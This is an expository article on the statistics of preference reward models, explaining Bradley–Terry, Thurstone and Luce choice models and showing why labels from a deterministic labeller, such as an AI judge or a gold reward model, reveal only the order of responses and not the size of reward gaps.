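# What a preference reward model recovers when labels come from a deterministic rule

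## Reward models, paired comparisons and the labeller

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers of language models train one because they cannot write down a formula for a good answer, but can usually find someone or something that can pick the better of two answers. They train the reward model on many of these comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it helped turn language models into chat assistants such as ChatGPT. When a language model makes the comparisons instead of people, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

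Given the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?", a language model might produce two responses: A, "Canberra", and B, "Canberra, which is a city in Australia". The labeller, whoever or whatever judges the pair, picks the better one, say A. The developers collect such verdicts over many prompts, and a data set may hold hundreds of thousands of verdicts. They then fit the reward model to these verdicts. The reward model is typically a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number, the score. Finally, they train the policy (the language model, regarded as a rule that gives every possible response a probability) to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for moving far from where it started.

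The labeller takes no part in that last step, so anything the policy learns about how much better one answer is than another comes from the reward model's scores.

### From verdicts to scores

A verdict is a choice and a score is a number, so the fit needs an assumption that links them. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who in 1929 used it to estimate the "playing strengths" of competitors in a tournament; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. In its reward-model form, the probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B is

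$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,A)$ is the score of response A to that prompt, and $A \succ B$ means "the labeller prefers A to B". The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula depends on the two scores only through their difference, $r(x,A) - r(x,B)$, which is called the reward gap. The probability that the labeller prefers A is one half when the scores are equal and close to 1 when the gap is large and positive.

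To fit the scores, the developers choose the reward model's parameters so that the observed verdicts come out as probable as possible. For one comparison with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Training minimises the average of $\ell$ over the data set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the result as logistic regression on reward differences, and nothing more exotic is going on. Some numbers help to give a feel for it:

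| Reward gap in favour of A | Probability that A wins | Loss if A wins | Loss if B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

A wide gap costs almost nothing when the verdict agrees with it and a great deal when the verdict goes the other way.

One feature of the scores is arbitrary under any labeller. Pick a number $c(x)$ for each prompt and add it to the score of every response to that prompt, so that the new score is $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. Then

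$$r'(x,A) - r'(x,B) = r(x,A) + c(x) - r(x,B) - c(x) = r(x,A) - r(x,B).$$

Adding $c(x)$ to the score of every answer to prompt $x$ leaves the gap between any two of those answers unchanged. Every probability and loss therefore stays the same, and no number of comparisons can favour one choice of $c(x)$ over another. Statisticians say the scores are identifiable (determined by unlimited data) only up to an additive constant for each prompt. A score of 3.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and it also means nothing that an answer about Australia scored higher than an answer about algebra. Researchers who want to compare several reward models have to fix the constant by convention. For example, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each model's scores so that the untrained policy's responses scored zero on average.

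Each prompt has its own free constant because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that this common restriction has no inherent advantage, and they also study comparisons between responses to different prompts. Such comparisons would tie the constants together and leave a single one for the whole data set. The separate constants hardly matter for training a policy, since adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change how those responses compare.

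Multiplying every score by two doubles the gaps between scores, and under the Bradley–Terry formula a gap of 2 predicts a different win rate from a gap of 1. The size of a gap is therefore supposed to carry information, but whether the labels contain that information depends on the labeller.

### Where the labels come from

The simplest case to picture is one person who judges the same pair repeatedly. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) count differences in the same annotator's judgments over time among the persistent sources of noise in preference data. For such a labeller, the Bradley–Terry probability is literally the share of occasions on which the person picks A.

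A pool of people can produce the same formula even if no member of it ever wavers. Sun and colleagues spell out how. Suppose each response has a true score, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it, so that a given annotator prefers A exactly when

$$r(x,A) + b_A > r(x,B) + b_B,$$

where $b_A$ and $b_B$ are that annotator's biases towards the two responses. Ask this annotator a hundred times and the answer is the same a hundred times. The chance enters when the developers draw an annotator from the pool. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution across annotators, the probability that a randomly drawn one prefers A is precisely $\sigma(r(x,A) - r(x,B))$. A large gap then stands for a near-unanimous crowd, whereas for the single person it stands for someone who seldom changes their mind. These are different facts about the world, though the fitted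 number looks the same.

Labellers in a pool often disagree. In *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data automatically, human annotators who could answer "A", "B" or "tie" agreed on just under 80% of 300 sampled pairs. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports frequent disagreement over open-ended questions, where two answers may be about equally good. It also notes that existing data sets typically have only about three annotators per item. Three votes can split in only four ways, so they give only a coarse measure of how divided a population is.

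The third source of labels is a fixed rule. A deterministic labeller always gives the same verdict on a given pair, so its preference probability is either 0 or 1. Three kinds occur in practice.

An AI judge is a language model prompted to say which of two responses is better. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), including the tokens that stand for the two responses, such as "A" and "B". Under greedy decoding, the software takes the most probable token. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, describe this as the typical way to extract a judgment and note that it discards the probabilities. A judge that puts 55% on A and 45% on B gives the same verdict as one that puts 99% on A. The output format can also limit the judge to a bare verdict. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), the judges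 are models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family that can return only a single field naming the winner as 0 or 1. How closely real judges behave like fixed rules has to be tested, and they have quirks such as sensitivity to the order of the two responses.

A larger reward model can also act as labeller. This gives researchers a "gold" score to treat as the truth when they study how training goes wrong. Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to score pairs of responses, and always marked the response with the higher score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of these comparisons. They had also tried drawing labels at random according to the gold model's probabilities, but found the outcomes noisier. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, update the experiment with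 a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They use both noiseless labels, which always favour the response with the higher gold score, and noisy labels, which they draw at random by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the gold scores. An adjustable noise scale controls how sensitive the draws are to the gap between the scores.

The last kind of labeller is an ordinary program. It might run the code in each response against a set of tests and choose the response that passes more of them. Its labels don't change from one occasion to the next or differ between annotators, as human labels can.

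### Hard and soft labels

A hard label names only the winner. A soft label gives a probability that each response wins, such as 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The loss extends to soft labels without trouble. If the label gives A the probability $q$, and $\Delta$ is the reward gap in favour of A, then

$$\ell = -q \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-\Delta),$$

which is the loss for "A wins" and the loss for "B wins", each weighted by its probability. Setting $q = 1$ gives back the hard-label loss from before.

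Soft labels come from counting votes or from reading the judge's token probabilities. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) sets $q$ to the fraction of annotators who prefer a response. In one of its data sets, two crowdworkers and two domain experts label every pair. In another, the annotators are several reward models trained towards different objectives. Each casts one vote, so several fixed rules together produce fractions that no single one could. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) converted the judge's log-probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2" into a pair of probabilities, repeated the query with the responses in the opposite order, and averaged the results. They said this conveys more information than a label that only marks the winner.

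A hard label records only which response was preferred, so it can come from a labeller who isn't deterministic. A person who prefers A on 70% of occasions still gives a hard label each time. No single label shows the 70%, but over many pairs of the same kind, about three in ten verdicts go the other way, and this disagreement affects the fit. Reward modelling relies heavily on pooling similar pairs in this way because exact repeats are rare. Sun and colleagues contrast it with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models based on more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, over 26,000 per model on average. In a reward-model data set, a response is usually compared with one other response, once, so its score has to come from what the reward model has learned about similar responses. If the labeller is a fixed rule, pooling has no underlying rate like the 70% to recover, because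 the rule always gives the same verdict on the same pair.

### One pair, the same answer every time

Suppose a labeller compares A, "Canberra", with B, "Canberra, which is a city in Australia", a thousand times and picks A every time. These choices don't show whether A is slightly better or far better.

We would say A is slightly better than B, but only because we know about Australia and about padding, and the labels do not contain that knowledge. If we replace B with "Sydney", which is wrong, a competent judge with a fixed preference for short answers still picks A a thousand times out of a thousand, so the two records are identical. A person might instead pick A about 650 times out of a thousand over the wordy answer and 995 times over the wrong one, and the Bradley–Terry fit would turn these counts into a small reward gap and a large one.

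In the gold-model experiments, the gold model may score two responses 2.1 and 2.0, or 5 and −3. The researchers have these scores, but the label records only which response scored higher, so the margin is lost. With an AI judge, it is debatable whether the judge's instructions define true margins at all, and nobody has a list of them to check against.

This matters in practice because people no longer supply most of the labels. Nathan Lambert, a post-training researcher, writes that reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) has become "a default method". In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he estimates that one human preference label in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. Recent open projects use the cheaper labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists more than ten language models used as annotators, including Claude 3.5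 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-120B. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) takes its judgments from a Qwen 3 model with 235 billion parameters, then trains reward models on the data with the standard Bradley–Terry loss. But according to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Lambert also offers a rule of thumb that human data is high in noise and low in bias, while AI-made preference data is the reverse. Low noise mostly helps in finding out which response is better, but the standard fit depends on noise to estimate how much better it is.

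## How a labeller's noise gives rewards a scale

A person asked repeatedly which of two nearly equal weights is heavier will give inconsistent answers, and more so the closer the weights are. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, used this inconsistency to build scales for qualities that no instrument measures, such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings. His only data were judgments that one specimen was better than another. A reward model fitted to comparisons also gets its scale from inconsistency in the judgments.

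### Fluctuating impressions

In Thurstone's model, each item produces an impression in the observer, and the impression of the same item fluctuates from one occasion to the next. When the observer compares two items, the one that happens to make the larger impression at that moment wins. Write $u_A$ for the typical impression that item A makes, $s_A$ for the standard deviation of its fluctuations, and $\rho$ for the correlation between the fluctuations of the two items. If the fluctuations follow a normal distribution, then

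$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_A - u_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The denominator is the spread of the difference between the two impressions. An observer may pick A very often because A seems much better or because the observer hardly wavers, and the win rate depends only on the ratio of the two quantities.

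The correlation allows for moods and contrasts. An observer in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, while an unusually fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse. A separate correlation for every pair would leave more unknowns than observed proportions, so Thurstone worked through five cases with different simplifying assumptions. In the simplest, Case V, every item has the same spread $s$. With no correlation, the formula then turns round into

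$$u_A - u_B = \sqrt{2}\; s\; \Phi^{-1}\big(P(A \succ B)\big),$$

so a win rate of 76% corresponds to a gap of one $s$.

Thurstone wrote the law for a single observer who judges each pair many times, and then extended it to groups in which each member judges each pair once. He thought the extension was safe if the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. A pool of annotators would be split in this way if half liked long answers and half disliked them.

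The scale reflects the labeller's judgments, whether or not they are correct. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone pointed out that the proportions in his law are proportions of similar judgments rather than correct ones, because there is no outside standard of correctness. If a labeller prefers a wrong answer to a right one 60% of the time, the wrong answer gets the higher score.

### Luce's choice axiom and logistic noise

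In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce arrived at nearly the same model by making an assumption about observable choices rather than inner impressions. His choice axiom holds that the relative odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available. If a café's customers choose coffee twice as often as tea, adding milk to the menu may draw customers from both, but they must still choose coffee twice as often as tea.

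Luce proved that choices obey the axiom exactly when each item has a positive value $v$ such that the probability of choosing A from a set $S$ is

$$P_S(A) = \frac{v_A}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}.$$

Yellott (1977), in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, restates this result for choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. For a set of two items, setting $u = \log v$ gives

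$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{v_A}{v_A + v_B} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}} = \sigma(u_A - u_B),$$

which is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Fang and colleagues note that critics often call the axiom too restrictive. The standard example is a commuter who takes the car half the time and a red bus the other half. If the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the axiom implies that the car's share falls to a third, although the commuter has no new reason to leave the car at home. This problem doesn't arise directly for a reward model because its data contain only pairs, but the fit still relies on what the axiom implies about chains of pairs.

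Thurstone's model produces Luce's formula if the noise has a different shape. Eric Holman and Anthony Marley found the right shape, and Yellott gives a short proof. Let item A make the impression $u_A - \log Y_A$, where $Y_A$ is a random waiting time with an exponential distribution and a mean of 1. Then A makes the larger impression exactly when $Y_A / v_A < Y_B / v_B$. This amounts to a race between two alarm clocks that go off at random, at average rates $v_A$ and $v_B$. The probability that A's clock rings first is

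$$\int_0^\infty v_A e^{-v_A t}\, e^{-v_B t}\, dt = \frac{v_A}{v_A + v_B}.$$

The noise term $-\log Y$ has a double exponential, or Gumbel, distribution, and the difference between two independent draws from it has a logistic distribution. Under both theories, the probability of winning is an increasing function of the difference in scores. That function is $\Phi$ when the difference in noise is normal and $\sigma$ when it is logistic. Luce published a table showing that the two theories give almost identical predictions for pairs.

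### Utility in units of noise

To find the unit in which the scores come, let the size of the noise vary. Suppose a labeller's impression of answer A to prompt $x$ is $u(x,A) + s\,\varepsilon_A$. Here $u(x,A)$ is the labeller's utility for the answer, $\varepsilon_A$ is a standard double exponential disturbance, and $s$ is the noise scale. The labeller picks A when

$$u(x,A) + s\,\varepsilon_A > u(x,B) + s\,\varepsilon_B \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A < \frac{u(x,A) - u(x,B)}{s}.$$

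The difference $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$ has a standard logistic distribution, so the probability of this event is $\sigma\big((u(x,A)-u(x,B))/s\big)$. Solving for the argument gives

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B \mid x)}{P(B \succ A \mid x)} = \frac{u(x,A) - u(x,B)}{s}.$$

The log-odds of A winning, which we can estimate by counting verdicts, equal the utility difference divided by the noise scale.

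Unlimited noisy labels would reveal every win rate exactly, and therefore every log-odds. If the comparisons link all the answers to a prompt, directly or through a chain, the Bradley–Terry fit then recovers

$$r(x,y) = \frac{u(x,y)}{s} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the arbitrary constant for each prompt. The ratio $u/s$ is identifiable up to that constant, but $u$ and $s$ separately are not, since doubling both leaves every win rate as it was. Yellott proves the counterpart for normal noise: changing the variance of the noise, or the correlation that all items share, does nothing that a rescaling of the scores cannot reproduce.

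A reward gap of 2 therefore means "twice the noise scale". Two gaps of 2 are the same difference in utility only if the noise scale is the same for both. Psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to stimuli, has an old maxim that relies on this assumption of equal noise: differences noticed equally often are equal, unless they are always or never noticed. The exception covers win rates of 0% and 100%, where the log-odds are infinite.

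Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, showed that the maxim can also fail between those extremes. He imagined three handwriting specimens, A, B and C. The spread of judgements is 1.5 times as large for B as for A, and 1.5 times as large for C as for B. B lies above A by the size of A's spread, and C lies above B by the size of B's spread. Judges then prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time, even though the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B. Thurstone thought equal spreads were a fair assumption for weights in identical cylinders but unlikely for English compositions.

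Prompts in a reward-model data set vary at least as much as compositions do. If a labeller's noise scale is 0.5 on arithmetic questions and 2 on poems, a 73% win rate means a utility difference of 0.5 between two arithmetic answers and 2 between two poems. The standard fit gives both pairs a reward gap of 1.

### The same utilities with a tenth of the noise

Suppose a labeller's utilities for three answers are 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, and the noise scale is 1. The labeller prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. These win rates give log-odds of 1 and 2, which add up to 3 for A over C. The model therefore predicts, without any comparison of the two, that the labeller will prefer A to C 95% of the time. Collecting labels for that pair would test the model.

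Now cut the noise scale to 0.1 and leave the utilities alone.

| Pair | Utility difference | Win rate, $s = 1$ | Reward gap, $s = 0.1$ | Frequency of reversals, $s = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 73% | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| B over C | 2 | 88% | 20 | 1 in 490 million |
| A over C | 3 | 95% | 30 | 1 in 11 trillion |

The quality of the answers hasn't changed, but the reward gaps are ten times as large because the unit has shrunk. A thousand comparisons of A with B would contain no reversals about 96% of the time. For B and C, or A and C, any realistic sample would look as if it came from a deterministic labeller.

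Thurstone knew that lopsided proportions make poor measurements. He noted that an observed proportion of 0.99 and one of 0.55 are not equally reliable, and worked out how much weight each should get. For logistic noise, the standard error of the log-odds estimated from $N$ comparisons is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N\,P\,(1-P)}}.$$

A less noisy labeller makes the order of the answers easier to learn but the distances between them harder to estimate. Reducing the standard error of the estimated reward gap to 0.1 takes about 500 comparisons when the true gap is 1, about 2.2 million when it is 10, and about 49 billion when it is 20. Even a crude estimate of a gap of 10 requires a few reversals, in which the labeller prefers the lower-reward answer, and so roughly 100,000 comparisons of equivalent pairs.

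Adding intermediate answers gets round this problem while some noise remains. If the data include nine more answers, spaced evenly between A and B, each differs from the next by 0.1 in utility. With a noise scale of 0.1, each step has a gap of 1 and a win rate of 73%. Five hundred comparisons at each of the ten steps, or 5,000 in all, would measure the total gap of 10 with a standard error of about 0.3. Thurstone's scales worked this way, and he remarked that they rest on comparisons between items an observer can barely tell apart, if at all. The method fails for a labeller with no noise, because no two answers of different utility are close enough to cause a reversal.

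### What tests of transitivity can detect

Researchers sometimes check whether preferences have an underlying scale by testing for stochastic transitivity, which extends "if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C" to probabilities. Suppose A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. The three standard conditions differ in what they then require of A against C:

| Condition | Requirement | With win rates of 73% and 88% |
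|---|---|---|
| Weak | $P(A \succ C) \ge \tfrac12$ | at least 50% |
| Moderate | $P(A \succ C) \ge \min\{P(A \succ B),\, P(B \succ C)\}$ | at least 73% |
| Strong | $P(A \succ C) \ge \max\{P(A \succ B),\, P(B \succ C)\}$ | at least 88% |

Any model in which the win probability rises with the difference in scores satisfies all three, and the Bradley–Terry prediction of 95% does so by a wide margin.

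*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a robust class of findings in which real choices violate strong transitivity but satisfy moderate transitivity. In an invented example, essay C is a copy of essay B with a typing error added, and readers prefer B to C 95% of the time. Essay A is on another theme, and readers prefer it to B 60% of the time. The typing error hardly matters when readers compare essays as different as A and C, so they might prefer A to C only 62% of the time. That rate satisfies the moderate condition but not the strong one, whereas Bradley–Terry would predict about 97%. He and Natenzon's model handles such cases by letting the ease of comparison vary from pair to pair, which in effect gives each pair its own noise scale.

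A labeller who follows a strict order without noise passes every one of these tests. If A always beats B and B always beats C, then A always beats C, so all three probabilities are 1 and each requirement holds. A perfect result on a test of strong transitivity is therefore no evidence that the labels contain distances. (A deterministic labeller whose verdicts run in a circle fails even the weak test.)

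A Bradley–Terry model with finite scores cannot produce a strict order exactly, because $\sigma$ never reaches 1. It only approaches such an order as the noise scale shrinks to zero. In that limit, A always beats B and C, and B always beats C, whether their utilities are 3, 2 and 0 or 300, 2 and 0.

Noisy labels may still carry no information about distances in utility. In *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) simulated a labeller who picks the higher-ranked item in any pair 90% of the time. This labeller meets the strong condition, since A beats C as often as A beats B. But a Bradley–Terry model that fits 90% for A over B and for B over C must predict nearly 99% for A over C. When Shah and colleagues fitted Thurstone's normal model to such data, its error stayed roughly constant as they added items, while the error of a more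 flexible method kept falling. Reversals measure preference strength only if they become rarer as the difference in utility grows, so randomly flipping one in ten of a deterministic labeller's labels adds no information about distances.

Shah and colleagues also proved a general result about how badly a single score per item can fit. They considered every model of the form

$$P(A \succ B) = F(w_A - w_B),$$

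where each item has one score $w$ and $F$ is any non-decreasing function with $F(t) = 1 - F(-t)$. For any number of items from four upwards, there are strongly transitive win probabilities that all these models miss by at least a fixed amount. The amount is an average squared error over all pairs, and it doesn't shrink as the number of items grows.

Their example involves four cars. In order of comfort they are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their fuel economies are 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre. A buyer always chooses a car that is more economical by at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise chooses by comfort, with some noise. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8, and car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8. In a model with one score per car, this means

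$$w_1 - w_2 > w_3 - w_4.$$

Adding $w_2 - w_3$ to both sides gives $w_1 - w_3 > w_2 - w_4$, so car 1 should beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4. But car 1 beats car 3 with probability 7/8, while car 2 always beats car 4 because it goes 12 kilometres further per litre. No choice of scores or $F$ removes this contradiction.

A labeller who always rejects a factual error but wavers over style would behave much like this buyer. A strict noiseless order, by contrast, fits the form $F(w_A - w_B)$, because Shah and colleagues allow $F$ to be a step from 0 to 1. With a step function, though, any scores in the right order fit equally well.

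### How much depends on the shape of the noise

Turning a win rate into a distance requires assuming a distribution for the noise, and different assumptions give different distances for the same win rate. The table below shows how much the distances differ in the example where A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. It adds a third candidate for the distribution of the difference between two disturbances, the Laplace distribution, which is more sharply peaked than the other two. In the table's last column, D is an answer that B beats 99.9% of the time.

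| Noise in the difference | Predicted win rate, A over C | Gap B–C ÷ gap A–B | Gap B–D ÷ gap A–B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.4% | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| Logistic | 95.3% | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| Laplace | 93.6% | 2.3 | 10.0 |

Thurstone had two replies to the objection. First, he defined the psychological scale as the spacing of items that makes the fluctuations normal, so he wasn't assuming anything about a scale that already existed. He called the scale "at best an artificial construct". Second, he said experiments can test the definition. If the impressions of one specimen are normal on a given spacing of the items, the impressions of the neighbouring specimens should be normal on the same spacing. He argued that only one shape of noise could pass this check across a whole series, and that a rectangular distribution clearly failed it. In *A Mental Unit of Measurement* he insisted that the normal distribution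 "is not blindly assumed. It is tested for." He admitted he had no proof that the normal distribution fits best, and said that finding one might be the most fundamental discovery in psychological measurement.

Such a test needs a lot of data. Even if the other two win rates were known exactly, it would take roughly 1,500 comparisons of A with C to separate the normal prediction from the logistic one by two standard errors. Yellott describes a large body of pair comparisons, collected by Richard Dawkins, that all three distributions fit very well. Distributions that are this hard to distinguish from data also give similar distances at ordinary win rates, but the distances diverge as reversals become rare. At a win rate of 99.9%, the gap, measured relative to the gap between A and B, is twice as large under the Laplace distribution as under the normal distribution.

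Another reply derives the noise from a principle. In Yellott's example, a person chooses among one cup of coffee, one cup of tea and one glass of milk, and then among ten identical servings of each. The probability of choosing coffee should presumably be the same in both cases. Among Thurstone-type models with independent noise, only double exponential noise guarantees this for any number of servings, and it leads to the logistic formula. The argument depends on the intuition that the probability should not change, and it concerns choices among many items, which reward-model data do not contain.

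Pairwise choices alone cannot establish that each item's noise is double exponential, because Yellott found other distributions whose differences are also logistic. Choices among three items single out the double exponential, although Yellott later constructed two other noise distributions that are indistinguishable from each other with three items. This ambiguity does not affect reward gaps, which depend only on the distribution of the difference in noise.

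Evidence from people's choices partly supports the objection. Shah and colleagues quote a 1997 study whose data "soundly rejected" every noise distribution it tried, although strong transitivity usually held. One response is to drop the assumed formula. Shah and colleagues show that, with one comparison for each pair of items, one can estimate any strongly transitive table of win probabilities almost as accurately as one that follows a known formula, although the best method they found may be too slow to compute. Under moderate or weak transitivity alone, no method can guarantee that the error shrinks as items are added. But a table of win probabilities doesn't give distances between items. To get those, one can keep a single score per item and also learn the function $F$ from the data, an approach Fang and colleagues reported in 2026. The shape of $F$ then has to come from how win rates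 vary between 0 and 1 across many pairs.

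## What a noiseless labeller reveals about rewards

Suppose a labeller has a utility $u(x,y)$ for every response $y$ to every prompt $x$, and always picks the response with the higher utility. This is the labeller of the previous section with the noise scale set to zero. Unlimited comparisons would reveal the complete order of the responses to each prompt, but a short proof shows that they would reveal nothing else about $u$.

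### Only the order

Take two utility functions, $u$ and $u'$. They produce the same label on every pair exactly when each prompt $x$ has a strictly increasing function $f_x$ such that

$$u'(x,y) = f_x\big(u(x,y)\big) \quad \text{for every response } y.$$

If such functions exist, the labels must agree, because a strictly increasing function keeps the larger of two numbers larger. For the converse, suppose the labels agree on every pair, and define $f_x$ by sending the number $u(x,y)$ to the number $u'(x,y)$ for each response $y$. If two responses have equal utility under $u$, the labeller calls a tie. The labels agree, so the responses also tie under $u'$, and $f_x$ sends their common utility to a single value. If $u(x,A) > u(x,B)$, the labeller picks A, so $u'(x,A) > u'(x,B)$ as well, and $f_x$ is strictly increasing. (If the labeller can't call ties, the proof needs the assumption that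 no two responses have equal utility.)

Suppose one labeller's utilities for answers A, B and C are 10, 9.9 and 0, and another's are 10, 0.1 and 0. To the first labeller B is almost as good as A, and to the second it is almost as bad as C. The function that sends 0 to 0, 9.9 to 0.1 and 10 to 10 is strictly increasing, so without noise the two labellers give identical verdicts forever. With a noise scale of 1 they would look quite different:

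| Utilities of A, B, C | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9.9, 0 | 52.5% | 99.995% | 99.995% |
| 10, 0.1, 0 | 99.995% | 52.5% | 99.995% |

Ten noisy comparisons of A with B would almost always settle which labeller was at work, whereas ten million noiseless ones would not.

The function $f_x$ can differ from prompt to prompt. Cubing the utilities for arithmetic questions but not those for poems changes no label, so we can't tell from noiseless labels whether a mistake in arithmetic matters more than a clumsy line in a poem. Noiseless labels leave a free increasing function for each prompt, where noisy labels left only a free constant.

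Noiseless labels can determine at most the order of the responses. There are $n!$ ways to order $n$ responses, so the labels together carry at most $\log_2(n!)$ bits. For three responses, that is under 2.6 bits, no matter how often the comparisons are repeated.

### Noisy and noiseless comparisons in sequential tasks

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) put results of this sort into a general framework in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For each kind of data, they ask which changes to the reward function would leave even an unlimited amount of data unchanged. They call these changes the invariances of the data. A use of the reward function, such as computing the best policy, also has invariances, which are the changes that don't affect its result. The data suffice for that use if every invariance of the data is also an invariance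 of the use.

Their setting is more general than a single response to a prompt. An agent moves between states by taking actions, and each move, or transition, earns a reward. The return of a stretch of behaviour is the sum of its rewards, with each step's reward counting $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A labeller compares two stretches by their returns.

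For a noisy labeller, Skalse and colleagues assume the logistic formula with a known noise scale. They prove in Theorem 3.8 that the win rates then determine the reward of every transition that can occur. The proof compares a single transition with an empty stretch, where nothing happens and the return is zero. The transition's reward is the noise scale times the log-odds that the labeller prefers it to the empty stretch. Because the empty stretch provides a zero point, it also fixes the additive constant. Comparisons of responses to a prompt have no such zero point, since a labeller may like or dislike even an empty reply.

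Three more theorems cover noiseless comparisons. The table leaves out rewards for impossible or unreachable transitions, because no comparison constrains them.

| What the labeller compares | Changes to the reward that the data can't detect |
|---|---|
| Stretches of behaviour, with logistic noise (3.8) | None |
| Stretches of behaviour, without noise (3.10) | At least a change of scale; at most any increasing change that keeps zero at zero |
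| Complete runs from the start, without noise (3.11) | At least a change of scale and potential shaping |
| Lotteries over complete runs, without noise (3.12) | Exactly a change of scale and potential shaping |

Potential shaping gives each state a number $\Phi$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Over a complete run, these added terms cancel except for the starting state's number. In Theorems 3.11 and 3.12, that number is the same for every starting state, so the returns of all runs shift by the same constant and their order stays the same.

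Theorem 3.10 gives two bounds because how much the labels determine about the rewards depends on the task, and Skalse and colleagues show that some tasks reach each bound. In one of their examples, an agent can repeat either of two actions, which earn 1 and $1+\gamma$. Taking the lower-reward action twice earns $1+\gamma$, the same as taking the higher-reward action once. The labeller marks these as tied, and any other reward function with the same labels must preserve the tie. The ratio of the two rewards is therefore fixed, and only their common scale is free. In another example, the agent earns something on its first move and nothing afterwards. Every stretch that includes the first move beats every stretch that doesn't, so the labels are the same whether that move earns 1 or 1,000. A single response to a prompt resembles this second task because it earns its reward once, with no other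 reward to add to it.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity than noiseless ones. Win rates give the noiseless order, since the preferred option in each pair wins more than half the time, but they can't be calculated from that order. Their results for noisy comparisons "rely very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise", they write, and also assume unlimited data, which would supply each win rate exactly. A labeller who errs equally often on every pair, like the one Shah and colleagues simulated, would not reveal distances. With only a few dozen labels, a noisy labeller may not even reveal the order.

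The extra ambiguity matters only for some uses. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are enough to compute the best policy in a fixed environment, but that noiseless comparisons are not enough when the outcomes of actions depend on chance.

### Sums and lotteries

The tie in the two-action example works as a measurement because it compares one reward with a multiple of another. Other kinds of structure also provide this comparison.

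Suppose an essay's utility is the sum of a fixed amount $a$ for each worked example and $c$ for each citation. If a noiseless labeller prefers an essay with three citations to one with two examples, then $3c > 2a$. If the same labeller prefers three examples to four citations, then $3a > 4c$. The ratio $c/a$ therefore lies between 0.67 and 0.75. Comparisons between longer essays would narrow this range further, but no number of them would determine $a$ or $c$ separately.

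The theory of conjoint measurement, which Luce and John Tukey published in 1964, generalizes this idea. *Measurement and Mind*, a critical review of measurement in psychology, quotes an early, hopeful claim that the theory's procedures "require only rank-ordered input, yet yield interval-scaled output". On an interval scale, it makes sense to say that one difference is twice another. The main condition, according to *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (Borsboom and Mellenbergh, 2004), is that two factors must have independent, additive effects on an increasing transformation of the outcome.

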